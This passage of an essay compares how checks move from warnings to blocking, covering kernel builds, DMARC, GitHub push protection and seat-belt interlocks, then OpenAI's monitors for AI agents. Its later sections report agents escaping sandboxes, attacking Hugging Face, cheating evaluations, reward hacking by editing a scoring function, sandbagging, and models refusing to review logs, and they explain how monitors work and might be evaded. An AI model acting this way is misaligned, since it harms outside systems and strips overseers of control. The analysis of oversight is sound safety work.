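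The rule has since become stricter in some places and looser in others. Petkov's *x86/defconfig* turned it on in the standard settings for the most common family of PC processors. But a backlog can appear without anyone writing new code. In April 2025, a new version of the GCC compiler added a warning that disrupted a kernel test release, as Corbet (2025) recounts in *Some __nonstring__ turbulence*.

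The warning concerned text stored without the zero byte that normally marks its end in the C programming language. Kernel developers often leave that byte out on purpose, such as when storing the 16 hexadecimal digits in exactly 16 bytes. Torvalds considered this correct and traditional, and found no reasonable way to suppress the warning for individual cases. He made this one type "just a warning" again.

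That August, Weißschuh (2025) proposed extending the rule to more stages of the build in *Enable CONFIG_WERROR for more build steps*. He wanted it to be mandatory for the small helper programs that run on the developer's own machine, which seemed safe because so little code was involved. The Linux kernel's developers adopted this part, but a later change to *scripts/Makefile.extrawarn* made it optional again. The mandatory rule could disrupt people who build old versions of the kernel with a new compiler, as developers do when they search past versions for the change that introduced a bug.

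## Who decides to start blocking, and what prompts them

Torvalds could make the kernel's warnings block without anyone's approval, and he put up with the complaints that followed. Most people who run a check are in a weaker position. A gate can be good for their organisation but bad for them, because they get the blame for its mistakes and little credit for the problems it prevents.

### Unequal blame

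When a gate wrongly stops a developer from releasing a change on a Friday afternoon, the developer asks who turned it on and finds out. When the gate prevents harm, there is no incident, and nobody can be sure there would have been one. If the check stays warn-only and a harmful change gets through, people will probably blame the developer who ignored the warning before they blame whoever left the check as warn-only.

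The ethics board that stopped the warfarin trial faced the same imbalance, because it knew about the delayed treatments but not about any bleeds the block had prevented.

The cost rule shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a harmful change in the invented scanner example now takes ten hours to clean up instead of five. As a gate, the scanner stops 20 harmful changes that its warnings would not have stopped, but it also makes 120 wrong blocks that waste an hour each. The engineer who decides whether to block has to deal with every wrong block but feels only a tenth of the harm from bad changes, because other teams do most of the cleanup.

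| | Organisation | Engineer who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 200 hours | 20 hours |
| Cost of wrong blocks | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Result of blocking | Gains 80 hours | Loses 100 hours |

The engineer keeps the warning. For the organisation, blocking pays once a harm is worse than six wrong blocks, but for the engineer a harm has to be worse than 60. More generally, if the person deciding feels a share *s* of the harm and a share *t* of the wrong blocks, the rule becomes

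*H*/*B* > (*t*/*s*) × (1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *h*))

Here *t* is 1 and *s* is 0.1, so the threshold is ten times higher. A more accurate scanner would help, but the engineer would gain nothing from blocking until the team cut the scanner's false alarms from 120 to fewer than 20.

The imbalance can also run the other way. Someone who feels all of the harm but only a tenth of the wrong blocks would start blocking when a harm was as bad as 0.6 wrong blocks, which is far too early for everyone else.

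Switching also takes upfront work, such as clearing the backlog and warning the people affected, while the benefit arrives gradually. Each month of delay loses only a month's benefit, so without a deadline, nobody has to act on any particular day.

### A rule that accepts monitoring

Email domain owners face this kind of imbalance. An owner who switches to `p=reject` but has forgotten about a billing system soon hears about it, because customers stop getting invoices. If the owner stays at `p=none` and a criminal forges the domain's address, much of the loss falls on whoever believes the message.

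The trial need not take long. Google's *Recommended DMARC rollout* advises owners that a week of reports is usually enough to reveal all their mail streams. If the reports show no problems, owners can start quarantining a small share of failing messages. Large organisations may need many months to fix all the problems the reports reveal, but an owner who has been at `p=none` for years is probably not waiting for more data.

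Big mailbox providers can change an owner's incentives because they can refuse the owner's mail. On 3 October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would need a DMARC record from February 2024. According to dmarcian, which helps organisations set up DMARC, this applies to anyone who sends either provider 5,000 or more messages a day. Yahoo gives no number in its *FAQs*, but warns that mail from senders who don't comply may go to the spam folder or bounce. Microsoft introduced a similar rule for its consumer email services in May 2025.

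This rule is a blocking gate, but the check it requires senders to set up can itself be warn-only. Email on Acid's *What DMARC Policy Should Senders Use in 2025?* (2024) gives the minimum policy as `p=none`. A bulk sender without a record therefore has a strong reason to publish one, but a sender already at `p=none` gets nothing more from the rule by enforcing and still risks losing mail. Yahoo does offer a small reward for enforcing, since it shows a company's logo beside its bulk mail only if the domain is at `p=quarantine` or `p=reject`.

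Many senders did only the minimum. Berezin observes that the number of DMARC records jumped when the requirement took effect, and writes that much of the internet "stopped precisely there".

The rule may not have held anyone back, since many of these owners had no record before it and might still have none without it. Demanding `p=reject` on four months' notice would also have blocked a lot of legitimate mail. The rule's weakness is that Google and Yahoo set no date for requiring enforcement, though Email on Acid reported that industry experts thought the providers would very likely require it later. In July 2026, Berezin was still asking what would move owners from publishing a policy to enforcing one.

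### A one-year deadline for US agencies

The US government had already used the same first step with a second deadline attached. On 16 October 2017, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to make their domains reject failing mail within a year. DHS can issue such orders, called binding operational directives, under a 2014 law. DHS's *BOD 18-01* set this schedule for email authentication:

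| Time after the order | What each agency had to do |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Send DHS a plan and start carrying it out |
| 60 days, then every 30 days | Report progress until the plan is complete |
| 90 days | Publish at least `p=none`, with an address for reports |
| One year | Publish `p=reject` |

The 90-day step is close to what Google and Yahoo later required. But DHS also required an address for reports, and agencies knew from the start when `p=none` would stop being acceptable. By the final deadline they had to apply `p=reject` to all failing mail, with no weaker policy for any subdomain.

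DHS based the order on its scans of agency networks and "a clear potential for harm", and did not cite a particular attack. It set no limit on how much legitimate mail an agency could lose, and offered no general way to opt out of `p=reject`. DHS warned in its guidance that poor planning can stop legitimate mail, especially messages that pass through mailing lists or automatic forwarding. The agencies had to pay for the work themselves, though DHS gave them guidance and free scanning software.

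The order probably also changed what officials could be blamed for. An official whose agency lost mail could point to the order, while one who stayed at `p=none` had to explain why. DHS could check compliance itself because DMARC records are public. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), an audit for Congress, confirms that DHS checked compliance with this order through its own scans and sent weekly reports to 99 agencies.

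Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) gives figures from Agari, an email security company that tracked the federal domains. In October 2017, about 18% of the domains had a DMARC record and fewer than 10% were at `p=reject`. A year later, 85% had a record and at least 74% were at `p=reject`. Adoption rose quickly at first, reaching 34% in November 2017 and 47% in December, according to eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies*.

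If the set of domains stayed roughly the same, about 70% of those that weren't rejecting failing mail started rejecting it within the year, or around 10% a month. Among popular domains that were collecting reports in 2025, the rate was about 1.5% a month.

The federal figure probably makes the switch look easier than it was, because the order also covered domains that send no mail. Many agencies also missed the deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *Many Federal Agencies Fail to Meet DMARC Implementation Deadline* (2018), and GAO found that many still hadn't met all the email and web requirements, which went well beyond DMARC. The Department of the Interior's inspector general found the department more than 90% compliant with its email and web security rules (*Department of the Interior Generally Complied with Email and Web Security Mandates*), but the department had no inventory of its public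 systems, so it couldn't be sure of fixing them all.

The order also required agencies to turn off 3DES, an old encryption method, on their mail servers, but some had trouble because they depended on outside vendors to do it. DHS granted a temporary exception in September 2018, seven months after the deadline for that step. The General Services Administration, which handles many government contracts, told GAO that DHS had not discussed vendor problems with it before issuing the order.

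Other DHS orders suggest that a deadline works better when an outsider can see whether people have met it. In 2015, DHS gave agencies 30 days to fix any critical vulnerability its scans found on their public systems, which previously had no time limit. GAO reports that agencies fixed 58% of them on time in the first year and 87% in the second, though the rate fell to 61% in the fourth year, which included a 35-day government shutdown.

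A 2016 order gave agencies 45 days to secure certain network devices. DHS couldn't scan these devices from outside, so it relied on what agencies told it. The agencies had dealt with about half of the devices after six months and didn't finish until October 2018. DHS's inability to scan the devices explains only part of the delay, because replacing old equipment is also harder than editing a DNS record or installing an update.

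### GitHub turns on blocking for everyone

GitHub, which hosts code for much of the software industry, was able to switch from warning to blocking for its users. Programs use secret keys to log in to other services, and developers sometimes leave one in code they upload, or "push", to GitHub. If the code is public, anyone can copy the key. GitHub's scanner could already find keys in uploaded code, but by the time it raised an alert, the key had leaked. In April 2022, GitHub began offering paying customers *push protection*, which scans code before GitHub accepts it and blocks the upload if it finds a key.

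GitHub had worked to reduce false alarms before it blocked anyone. A key can look like any other string of random characters, so in 2021 GitHub changed the format of its own keys to make them easy to recognise, and began working with other companies to change theirs too. The scanner could detect more than 100 types of key, but GitHub launched the gate with only the 69 it could identify most accurately.

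A blocked developer can override the gate by choosing one of three reasons: the flag is a false alarm, the key is only for testing, or the developer will fix the problem later. If the developer promises to fix it later, the system opens an alert that the project's administrator can also see.

GitHub then extended push protection to more users in stages. In May 2023, it made the feature free for all public projects that chose to turn it on. That August, GitHub let individual users turn it on for their own uploads and announced in *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations* (2023) that it would "soon" be the default for users on the free plan. At the end of February 2024, GitHub started turning it on for every user's uploads to public projects. Users can still override a block or turn push protection off, though GitHub advises them to leave it on and make exceptions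 when they need to.

GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) introduced the new default by citing more than a million leaked keys in the first eight weeks of the year. GitHub had promised the default more than six months earlier, so those leaks weren't the original reason for it.

The cost rule strongly favours this gate. GitHub's *Push protection is generally available, and free for all public repositories* (2023) estimates that in its first year the gate prevented 17,000 potential leaks and saved developers 95,000 hours of replacing exposed keys and repairing the damage. That is about 5.6 hours per leak. In a 2023 university study that GitHub cites, 75% of the findings from GitHub's scanner were real, compared with 46% for the next best tool. The gate may be more precise than the scanner as a whole, since it blocks only on types of key that the scanner identifies well.

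Suppose that overriding a wrong block takes one minute and that an alert comes too late to save any of this work, so *h* is zero. At 75% precision, blocking then saves time overall if a leak takes more than 20 seconds to deal with. The gate would still be worthwhile even if GitHub's estimate were a hundred times too high.

GitHub also shows organisations how many keys the gate has blocked and how often developers have overridden it, so someone defending the gate can answer complaints with the number of leaks it has prevented. When organisations choose which types of key to block, they can see the share of false alarms and overrides for each type.

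GitHub says the default had blocked millions of keys in public projects by 2025, but leaks remained common. In 2024, GitHub counted more than 39 million leaked secrets across its service, and GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) found 23.8 million new ones in public code. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked keys, so it has an interest in large totals, and the two companies may count differently.

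Neither total measures how much the default reduced leaks, because the amount of code keeps growing. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that developers saved 42.7% more changes to public projects in 2025 than the year before. Some leaks also get past the gate because it doesn't recognise the key. GitGuardian found 1.28 million leaked keys for AI services in 2025, up 81% from the year before, and keys from newer vendors were much more likely to get past it.

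GitHub can now skip the warning stage when it starts detecting a new type of key. In April 2026, it added detectors for three types of Cloudflare key with blocking on by default, so nobody has to remember to switch them to blocking later (GitHub, *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements*, 2026).

### What a provider can decide for its customers

Changes to defaults also explain much of the improvement in web security over the past decade. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* compares protections that infrastructure providers can turn on with protections that each site owner must finish setting up. Its June 2026 figures come from 819,002 popular sites.

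| Protection | State in June 2026 | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections | 80.3% of sites | Largely browsers, hosts and networks |
| Encryption designed to resist quantum computers | 44% of sites | Mostly Cloudflare and Google |
| Content policy that bans unmarked scripts in the page | 46.8% of policies still include the setting that permits them | Each site's owner |
| Full set of options for forcing encrypted connections | 21% of sites that use the feature | Each site's owner |

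Cloudflare accounts for most of the growth in the use of a header that tells browsers where to send error reports. About 12,000 sites used the header in 2020, and 289,021 did in 2026. Around 97% of those sites send their reports to Cloudflare, which had turned the feature on for its customers.

Report URI sells tools that help site owners move from warnings to blocking, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the raw data is public. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the two groups of protections carry different risks. A browser that doesn't support the new encryption can use the old kind, and the page still loads. A strict content policy can break a page, and a provider like Cloudflare doesn't know which scripts the site's owner meant to include. Providers may have turned on the protections that were least likely to cause complaints.

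GitHub could choose a blocking default because a leaked key looks much the same in everyone's code. A provider that can't rely on such similarity may choose to warn instead, as Shopify did when it sent one report-only content policy for thousands of shops.

### When other people bear the wrong blocks

Someone who decides for others whether to start blocking may also bear too little of the harm from mistaken blocks. In spring 2014, criminals used secretly collected data on who knew whom to send millions of people phishing messages that appeared to come from friends or contacts with Yahoo accounts. In early April, during the attack, Yahoo published a strict DMARC policy for its main domain. AOL did the same that year.

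Jones (2015), in *Yahoo to Expand Use of Strict DMARC Policy*, reports that the policies curtailed the abuse, though he gives no figures and was writing on the website of the group that promotes DMARC. Yahoo was satisfied enough to extend its policy to more domains that year. But the policy also affected people who used Yahoo addresses on mailing lists, and the volunteers and companies that ran those lists. Yahoo acknowledges that its policy can interfere with uses that its customers have authorised but receivers can't verify.

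Yahoo couldn't ignore the harm from the attack, while wrongly blocked messages partly affected people outside the company. That combination makes a quick switch to blocking more likely but doesn't justify it, and the current DMARC standard advises against `p=reject` for domains like Yahoo's.

The US government went further with seat belts by replacing a warning with a blocking gate, but Congress reversed the decision. In the early 1970s, only 12–15% of Americans wore seat belts. From January 1972, new cars without automatic protection such as air bags had to have a light and a buzzer that came on if someone in the front seat had not buckled up. Drivers could silence the buzzer by leaving the belt fastened behind them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then required new cars from 15 August 1973 to have an *ignition interlock*, which stopped the engine from starting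 until the people in front had buckled up.

NHTSA had done little testing. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one study that the agency had funded beforehand, which used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, about 50% in cars with a buzzer and 56% in cars with the interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

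On the road, the interlock made much more difference than the trial had suggested. Observers in several cities found that 59% of drivers in 1974 cars with the interlock wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with the buzzer. A larger survey of 19 cities found 67% and 28%. The trial probably overstated the buzzer's effect, because people rarely tamper with rental cars. The gain later shrank as many owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock.

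This gate succeeded by the measure it was designed to improve. But its sensors were unreliable, many people found the belts uncomfortable, and a driver couldn't let the engine idle without buckling up. Nearly every unbelted trip ends safely, so almost every time the gate kept the car from starting, the driver saw an inconvenience and no benefit. The annoyance fell on drivers, who could write to their representatives, and very little of it reached NHTSA, which was trying to reduce deaths across the country.

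The House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to end the seat-belt interlock requirement, after what Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* describes as a large volume of angry mail. In October 1974, 14 months after the interlock became compulsory, Congress banned NHTSA from requiring it. The failed gate also led to a limit on warnings, because the same law banned the agency from requiring a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds.

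The short reminder that replaced both had almost no effect. In a study of rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with the new reminder wore their belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder. The ban was still in force 30 years later. By 2002, belt use had reached 75%, which the Transportation Research Board attributes largely to state laws that fined people for not wearing a belt. Like the interlock, those laws required drivers to buckle up, but an unbelted driver could still start the car.

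### Which conditions recur

These four cases all had someone with the authority to start blocking, and they differ in most other ways.

| | US agencies, 2017 | GitHub, 2024 | Yahoo, 2014 | Seat belts, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | DHS | GitHub | Yahoo | NHTSA |
| Trigger | Scan results | Continuing leaks | Phishing attack | Low belt use and delays to air bags |
| Date | One year after the order | "Soon", then about six months later | During the attack | Fixed date for new cars |
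| Stated error limit | None | "High confidence", with no figure | None | None |
| Who paid for the clean-up | Each agency | GitHub improved the scanner, developers removed their keys | Mostly users and mailing lists | Carmakers and drivers |
| Override | No general exemption | Choose a reason | None for the sender | Many drivers disconnected the device |
| Result | Domains rejecting failing mail rose from under 10% to at least 74% | Millions of keys blocked | Less abuse, with no published figure | Belt use roughly doubled, then Congress banned the requirement |

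Every case involved **an owner with authority**, including Torvalds's change to the kernel and Google's compiler checks. An owner like this may be necessary for a switch that affects many people at once. But NHTSA had authority too, so authority can explain why a switch happens but not why it lasts.

The evidence that **setting a date** helps is stronger than the number of cases suggests. DHS and the mail providers both began by requiring at least `p=none`, but only DHS set a date for moving beyond it, and the federal domains moved much faster. DHS also had legal power over its agencies and checked on them every week, so the faster move can't be attributed to the date alone. Torvalds and Yahoo switched without announcing a date in advance.

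An incident or a mandate prompted three of the four switches in the table. GitHub had a steady stream of leaks rather than one major incident. Google's engineers and Torvalds acted mainly because they had found that people ignore warnings, so an organisation can start blocking without waiting for an incident or a mandate.

**An easy override** helped GitHub start blocking, and the kernel's developers could also turn their gate off. DHS started blocking without an override. In the seat-belt case, some drivers found it easier to disconnect the interlock than to comply with it, and a driver who disconnected it to move the car a few metres then had no interlock on the motorway. GitHub's users can override a single block without turning the gate off.

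Google is the only full example of **central clean-up**, because its engineers wrote the repairs for everyone else. GitHub did part of the work by making keys easier to recognise, and avoided most of the backlog by checking new uploads. The federal agencies had to do their own repairs. Agencies that missed deadlines in the DHS orders GAO examined blamed a lack of money, staff and expertise, among other things, so central help might have allowed more of them to finish on time.

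The evidence for **a stated error limit** also comes from Google, which allows no effective false positives in its compiler errors. GitHub chose its types of key by accuracy but published no cut-off. A limit still helps the person deciding, because it settles in advance how many wrong blocks are acceptable. Without one, the first angry complaint can look like proof that the gate has failed.

These cases are a poor sample because they include only those that somebody wrote about. GitHub, Yahoo and Google had reasons to publicise a success, and the interlock is famous because it took an act of Congress to remove it. A team that turns on a gate, gets complaints and turns it off the next day usually leaves no report. Some of those teams may also have had an owner, a date and an easy override.

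The federal agencies that finished late are a partial check on this bias, since they had the same order and deadline as those that finished on time. A large company could run a better test by giving a random half of its teams a date to start blocking, then counting how many teams in each half are blocking a year later.

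## AI monitors that alert people after an agent has acted

OpenAI has most of the advantages that helped Google turn compiler warnings into errors. When its staff use AI agents to write code, OpenAI controls the agents, the monitor that reviews them and the computers they run on, so it can start blocking without anyone else's agreement. But its main monitor for these agents began by reporting what an agent had done and leaving people to respond.

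In March 2026, OpenAI described a system in which its GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviewed 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. The rest came mostly from unusual setups that OpenAI hadn't yet connected. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the model reviewed the agent's tool use and *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, after each session ended. The more serious cases went to people within 30 minutes. An agent that did something dangerous at the start of a three-hour session could therefore keep working until the end before anyone was alerted, although AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* calls the monitoring "real-time". OpenAI hoped to eventually check actions before they run.

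The monitor caught agents trying to upload files to the public internet, and others calling on more copies of themselves to get around a restriction. OpenAI thought these agents were too eager to finish their tasks, and it had found no sabotage. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had independently reported. This is a fairly easy test, since the incidents employees notice are probably also the easiest for a monitor to find.

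### How many alerts people can read

AiNews puts the number of agent interactions in the tens of millions, so even a tiny error rate makes a lot of work. The next table shows how many false alarms people would receive for every 10 million harmless sessions, and how long reading them would take at ten minutes each.

| Harmless sessions wrongly sent to people | False alarms | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
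| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 16,667 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,667 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 167 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 17 hours |

If the false-alarm rate is one in 1,000, one person would need about a year to review the false alarms. OpenAI can reduce this work by alerting people only to the worst cases, but it will miss more of the less obvious ones.

A false alarm from an after-the-fact monitor does little harm because the agent has already finished and isn't interrupted. People can therefore tolerate many more mistakes from such a monitor than from a gate.

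An alert can prevent only harm that hasn't happened yet. In the cost rule, *h* is the chance that a warning alone stops the harm. If an agent deletes a database in one command, *h* is zero, however carefully people read their alerts. If an agent spends weeks working its way into a system, someone who responds to an alert within an hour can prevent nearly all the damage. After-the-fact monitors are therefore much better suited to slow attacks than to sudden, irreversible mistakes.

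### The Hugging Face break-in

The first big test of this kind of monitor was a slow attack, but the monitor did not cover it. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities.

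About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes worked together through a message board, trying to cheat on the evaluation. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

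OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the agents its staff used and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The monitoring missed some runs in which models could use tools, including this evaluation. OpenAI later concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. That is plausible, but the company responsible made that judgement in hindsight, and detecting the attack would not necessarily have stopped it.

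People at OpenAI had seen some of the warning signs. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that a team noticed agents using a message board in late May and decided not to interfere, halt the work or tell anyone more senior. In early July, agents broke into the internal software store that hosted their messages and caused an outage. OpenAI recognised the scale of the problem only after agents attacked its own infrastructure on 19 July.

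The team that saw the message board may have had a reasonable excuse. Agents sometimes need to communicate, and OpenAI's technical report describes this as risky but not wrong in itself. The team might have responded the same way if a monitor had alerted it in May. It was free to decide that what it saw didn't matter, just as a developer is free to dismiss a warning.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its most advanced models, including Astra, which it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. In August, a larger training run for a later model was still on hold.

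OpenAI also rebuilt the monitoring. In an August statement quoted by Mowshowitz, it set out new rules that changed what the system covered and how people had to respond to an alert.

| | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | Extended to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and to everything Astra does with tools |
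| Time to alert | Within 30 minutes for serious cases | Target of 30 minutes |
| What people must do | Review the case | For the most serious alerts, pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| Does the system check each action before it runs? | No | No |

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it then extended the rule to the rest of Astra's work with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

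Most of these changes extend warning monitors to more agents. The pausing rule goes further by stopping work while people are unsure, whereas an ordinary warning lets it continue. Staff no longer have to prove danger before they act, and someone who pauses an expensive run by mistake can point to the rule.

The rule is still not a blocking gate. The system may take 30 minutes to raise the alert and staff may take another 30 to investigate, so an agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 more actions before anyone pauses it. The rule also depends on people to pause the agent, which OpenAI says it expects them to do.

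OpenAI introduced one real gate in August, but it applies to the environments where agents work rather than to their actions. Astra may train only in environments that meet additional security requirements, and a significant number of its workloads were on hold because they didn't meet them. This backlog resembles the old violations in a codebase. OpenAI blocked the workloads first and left the repairs for later, as Torvalds did with the kernel.

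The break-in probably wasn't the only reason for these changes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was slowing down because its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", and Mowshowitz suspects this mattered more than the break-in. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, OpenAI had also taken a popular internal model out of use for further testing before it disclosed the break-in.

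On 30 July, Anthropic reported three similar incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. As at OpenAI, the models were deliberately run without some of their safeguards. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed changes the company had already made.

### Four layers and then a person

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the system's layers. The first is a set of *activation probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. In the layers above, a model reviews the session, an agent investigates it, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond to what is left.

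An invented example shows why layers help. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million sessions are harmful, and each layer passes on 95% of the harmful sessions it sees and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful sessions left | Harmless sessions left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| After the probes | 950 | 499,950 | 0.2% |
| After the reviewing model | 903 | 24,998 | 3.5% |
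| After the investigating agent | 857 | 1,250 | 41% |

Three mediocre checks in a row reduce half a million false alarms to 1,250, while the share of harmful sessions caught falls only from 95% to 86%. This assumes the layers make unrelated mistakes. If the probes and the reviewing model tend to wrongly flag the same harmless sessions, many more false alarms will reach people. A harmful session that the probes miss may never reach the better checks.

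The same design makes the system harder to turn into a gate. A ten-minute investigation does no harm after the agent has acted, but an agent that had to wait for one before every risky command would get little done. The probes are fast enough to block commands in time, but 99.8% of their flags in the example are wrong.

OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic for cases the system missed. Like the employee reports in March, the recorded incidents are limited to cases that somebody noticed. Outside testers have also found gaps in the system.

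OpenAI has another reason to be cautious about blocking during training. After the August statement, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked what happens when the monitor catches an agent misbehaving in a training run. If OpenAI shuts down that session and continues training, the model may learn from the sessions the monitor missed and get better at evading it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that many details were still unsettled but that the company was trying to be careful about this. Hospital staff also evaded a gate when they entered false values to stay below an alert threshold, but training could teach the same habit to every copy of a model.

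In late 2026, OpenAI still treated blocking and monitoring as separate safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists both, and its heading for models used inside the company is about testing them and closely monitoring their behaviour. *How we measure alignment* (2026), from December, presents monitoring as a way to find out how models behave, which doesn't require the monitor to stop anything. OpenAI relies on alerts even though alternatives exist, since another of its monitors can pause an agent's session and Claude Code's classifier denies commands before they run.

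### What AI auditors catch

Investigating what AI agents did can involve a lot of reading. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the Hugging Face incident, the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. METR's small team had to give most of the reading to AI models, which cost roughly $400,000. METR warned that these models were often unreliable and that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

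In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured the reliability of AI monitors using agent logs that METR's reviewers had labelled by hand. The logs came from agents working on test problems. In some, the agent had cheated (*reward hacking*). For example, one model that had to write a program for a coding contest instead edited the scoring function so that it always gave a passing grade. In others, the agent had hidden its abilities (*sandbagging*).

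Hall and Thompson gave the logs to five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, and kept METR's original instructions as far as possible. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

These detection rates are high, but whether the alerts are useful depends on how common misbehaviour is. At a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the number of false alarms for each real catch would be:

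| Sessions with misbehaviour | False alarms per real catch | Reading time per catch, at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.6 | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 31 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 62 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 625 | 52 hours |

As a gate, the same auditor would stop one harmless session in 20, whatever the base rate.

Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every case, the more false alarms they got. They don't think the auditors are good enough for work that requires catching nearly everything, but consider them extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Errors matter less for an estimate because someone who knows the error rates can correct for them. If 2% of 10,000 sessions involve misbehaviour, the auditor flags 160 of those 200 sessions (80%) and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones (5%), which is 6.5% of all sessions. Subtracting the 5%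 false alarm rate from 6.5%, then dividing by the 75-point gap between the two rates, gives the true 2%.

The estimate is less reliable for rare behaviour. If the real false-positive rate were 5.1% instead of 5%, the estimate would be too high by about 0.13 percentage points. That error hardly matters if the behaviour's true rate is 2%, but if the true rate is one in 1,000, the estimate would be more than double what it should be.

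The detection rates may not carry over to ordinary work. Researchers typically produce sandbagging examples by telling a model to do badly and then removing the instruction from its reasoning, and a model that sandbagged without being told to might look different. Hall and Thompson therefore added a second set of logs, of risky actions that agents had taken for real users.

Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, were also meant to be tested, but both refused to review the logs. Different instructions would probably have gotten them to do so. Still, a company that relies on such a monitor has to decide what happens to a session when the monitor refuses to review it, just as Cloudflare had to decide what happens to web traffic when its bot filter fails.

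### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Most of these monitors depend on what a model writes, and models may be writing down less of what matters. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why this worries the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

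Lindsey's team used to aim mainly for a complete account of the mechanisms inside a neural network. It now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. In principle, these monitors could detect plans that don't appear in the model's text.

Anthropic already uses monitors of this kind in production, but not as a primary line of defence, because they aren't reliable enough. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026) summarises Lindsey's post as saying that they can catch problems text-based monitors miss and warn when a model's internal reasoning looks abnormal. That makes them worth adding to other monitors despite their unreliability, provided someone investigates what they flag.

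The shift away from written reasoning also makes any trial period less informative. A company might measure a text-based monitor's errors for six months on one model, find them acceptable and then release a new model that writes down less of its reasoning. The same monitor would probably have a lower detection rate on the new model. The Linux kernel had a milder version of this problem when a new compiler produced new warnings for old code. The compiler listed the new violations, but a monitor's misses go unreported, so someone has to test the monitor again with each new model.

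### How the software record's predictions have held up

**Low base rates** of misbehaviour should make most alerts false and so discourage blocking. OpenAI's design is consistent with this, since it puts four automated layers ahead of its staff, who must pause work only for the most serious alerts. The true base rate is uncertain, however, and events in the summer of 2026 suggest that misbehaviour was far from rare in some evaluations. Where one session in ten is harmful, even Hall and Thompson's auditors would be right more often than not, so OpenAI may have a good case for blocking in such environments long before it has one for everyday coding.

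**Reviewer fatigue** is a known worry inside OpenAI. An employee who posts as roon wrote that people get tired of "fake or minor issues and stop looking". But there isn't yet good evidence that this has happened to OpenAI's reviewers. The team that saw the message board in May did look, and its failure was in what it decided. OpenAI could measure fatigue by mixing simulated attacks into the alerts that people review, as Anthropic's experiment did with permission prompts.

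OpenAI said in March that it wanted to check actions before they run, but it did not commit to a deadline or an acceptable error rate. Without either, the monitor would be expected to stay warn-only, and eight months later OpenAI's main internal system still worked by alerting people. This is weak evidence, because few of the email domains that were collecting reports switched to blocking within eight months either.

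The break-in prompted rapid change at OpenAI, as the phishing attack did at Yahoo. Within about a month of disclosing it, OpenAI had paused training, extended its monitoring and told staff to stop work when in doubt. But it did not make the monitor block individual actions. The monitor had failed in July because it wasn't running, so the obvious fix was to run it in more places. Blocking would be harder to put off after an incident in which the alert arrived on time but the damage had already been done.

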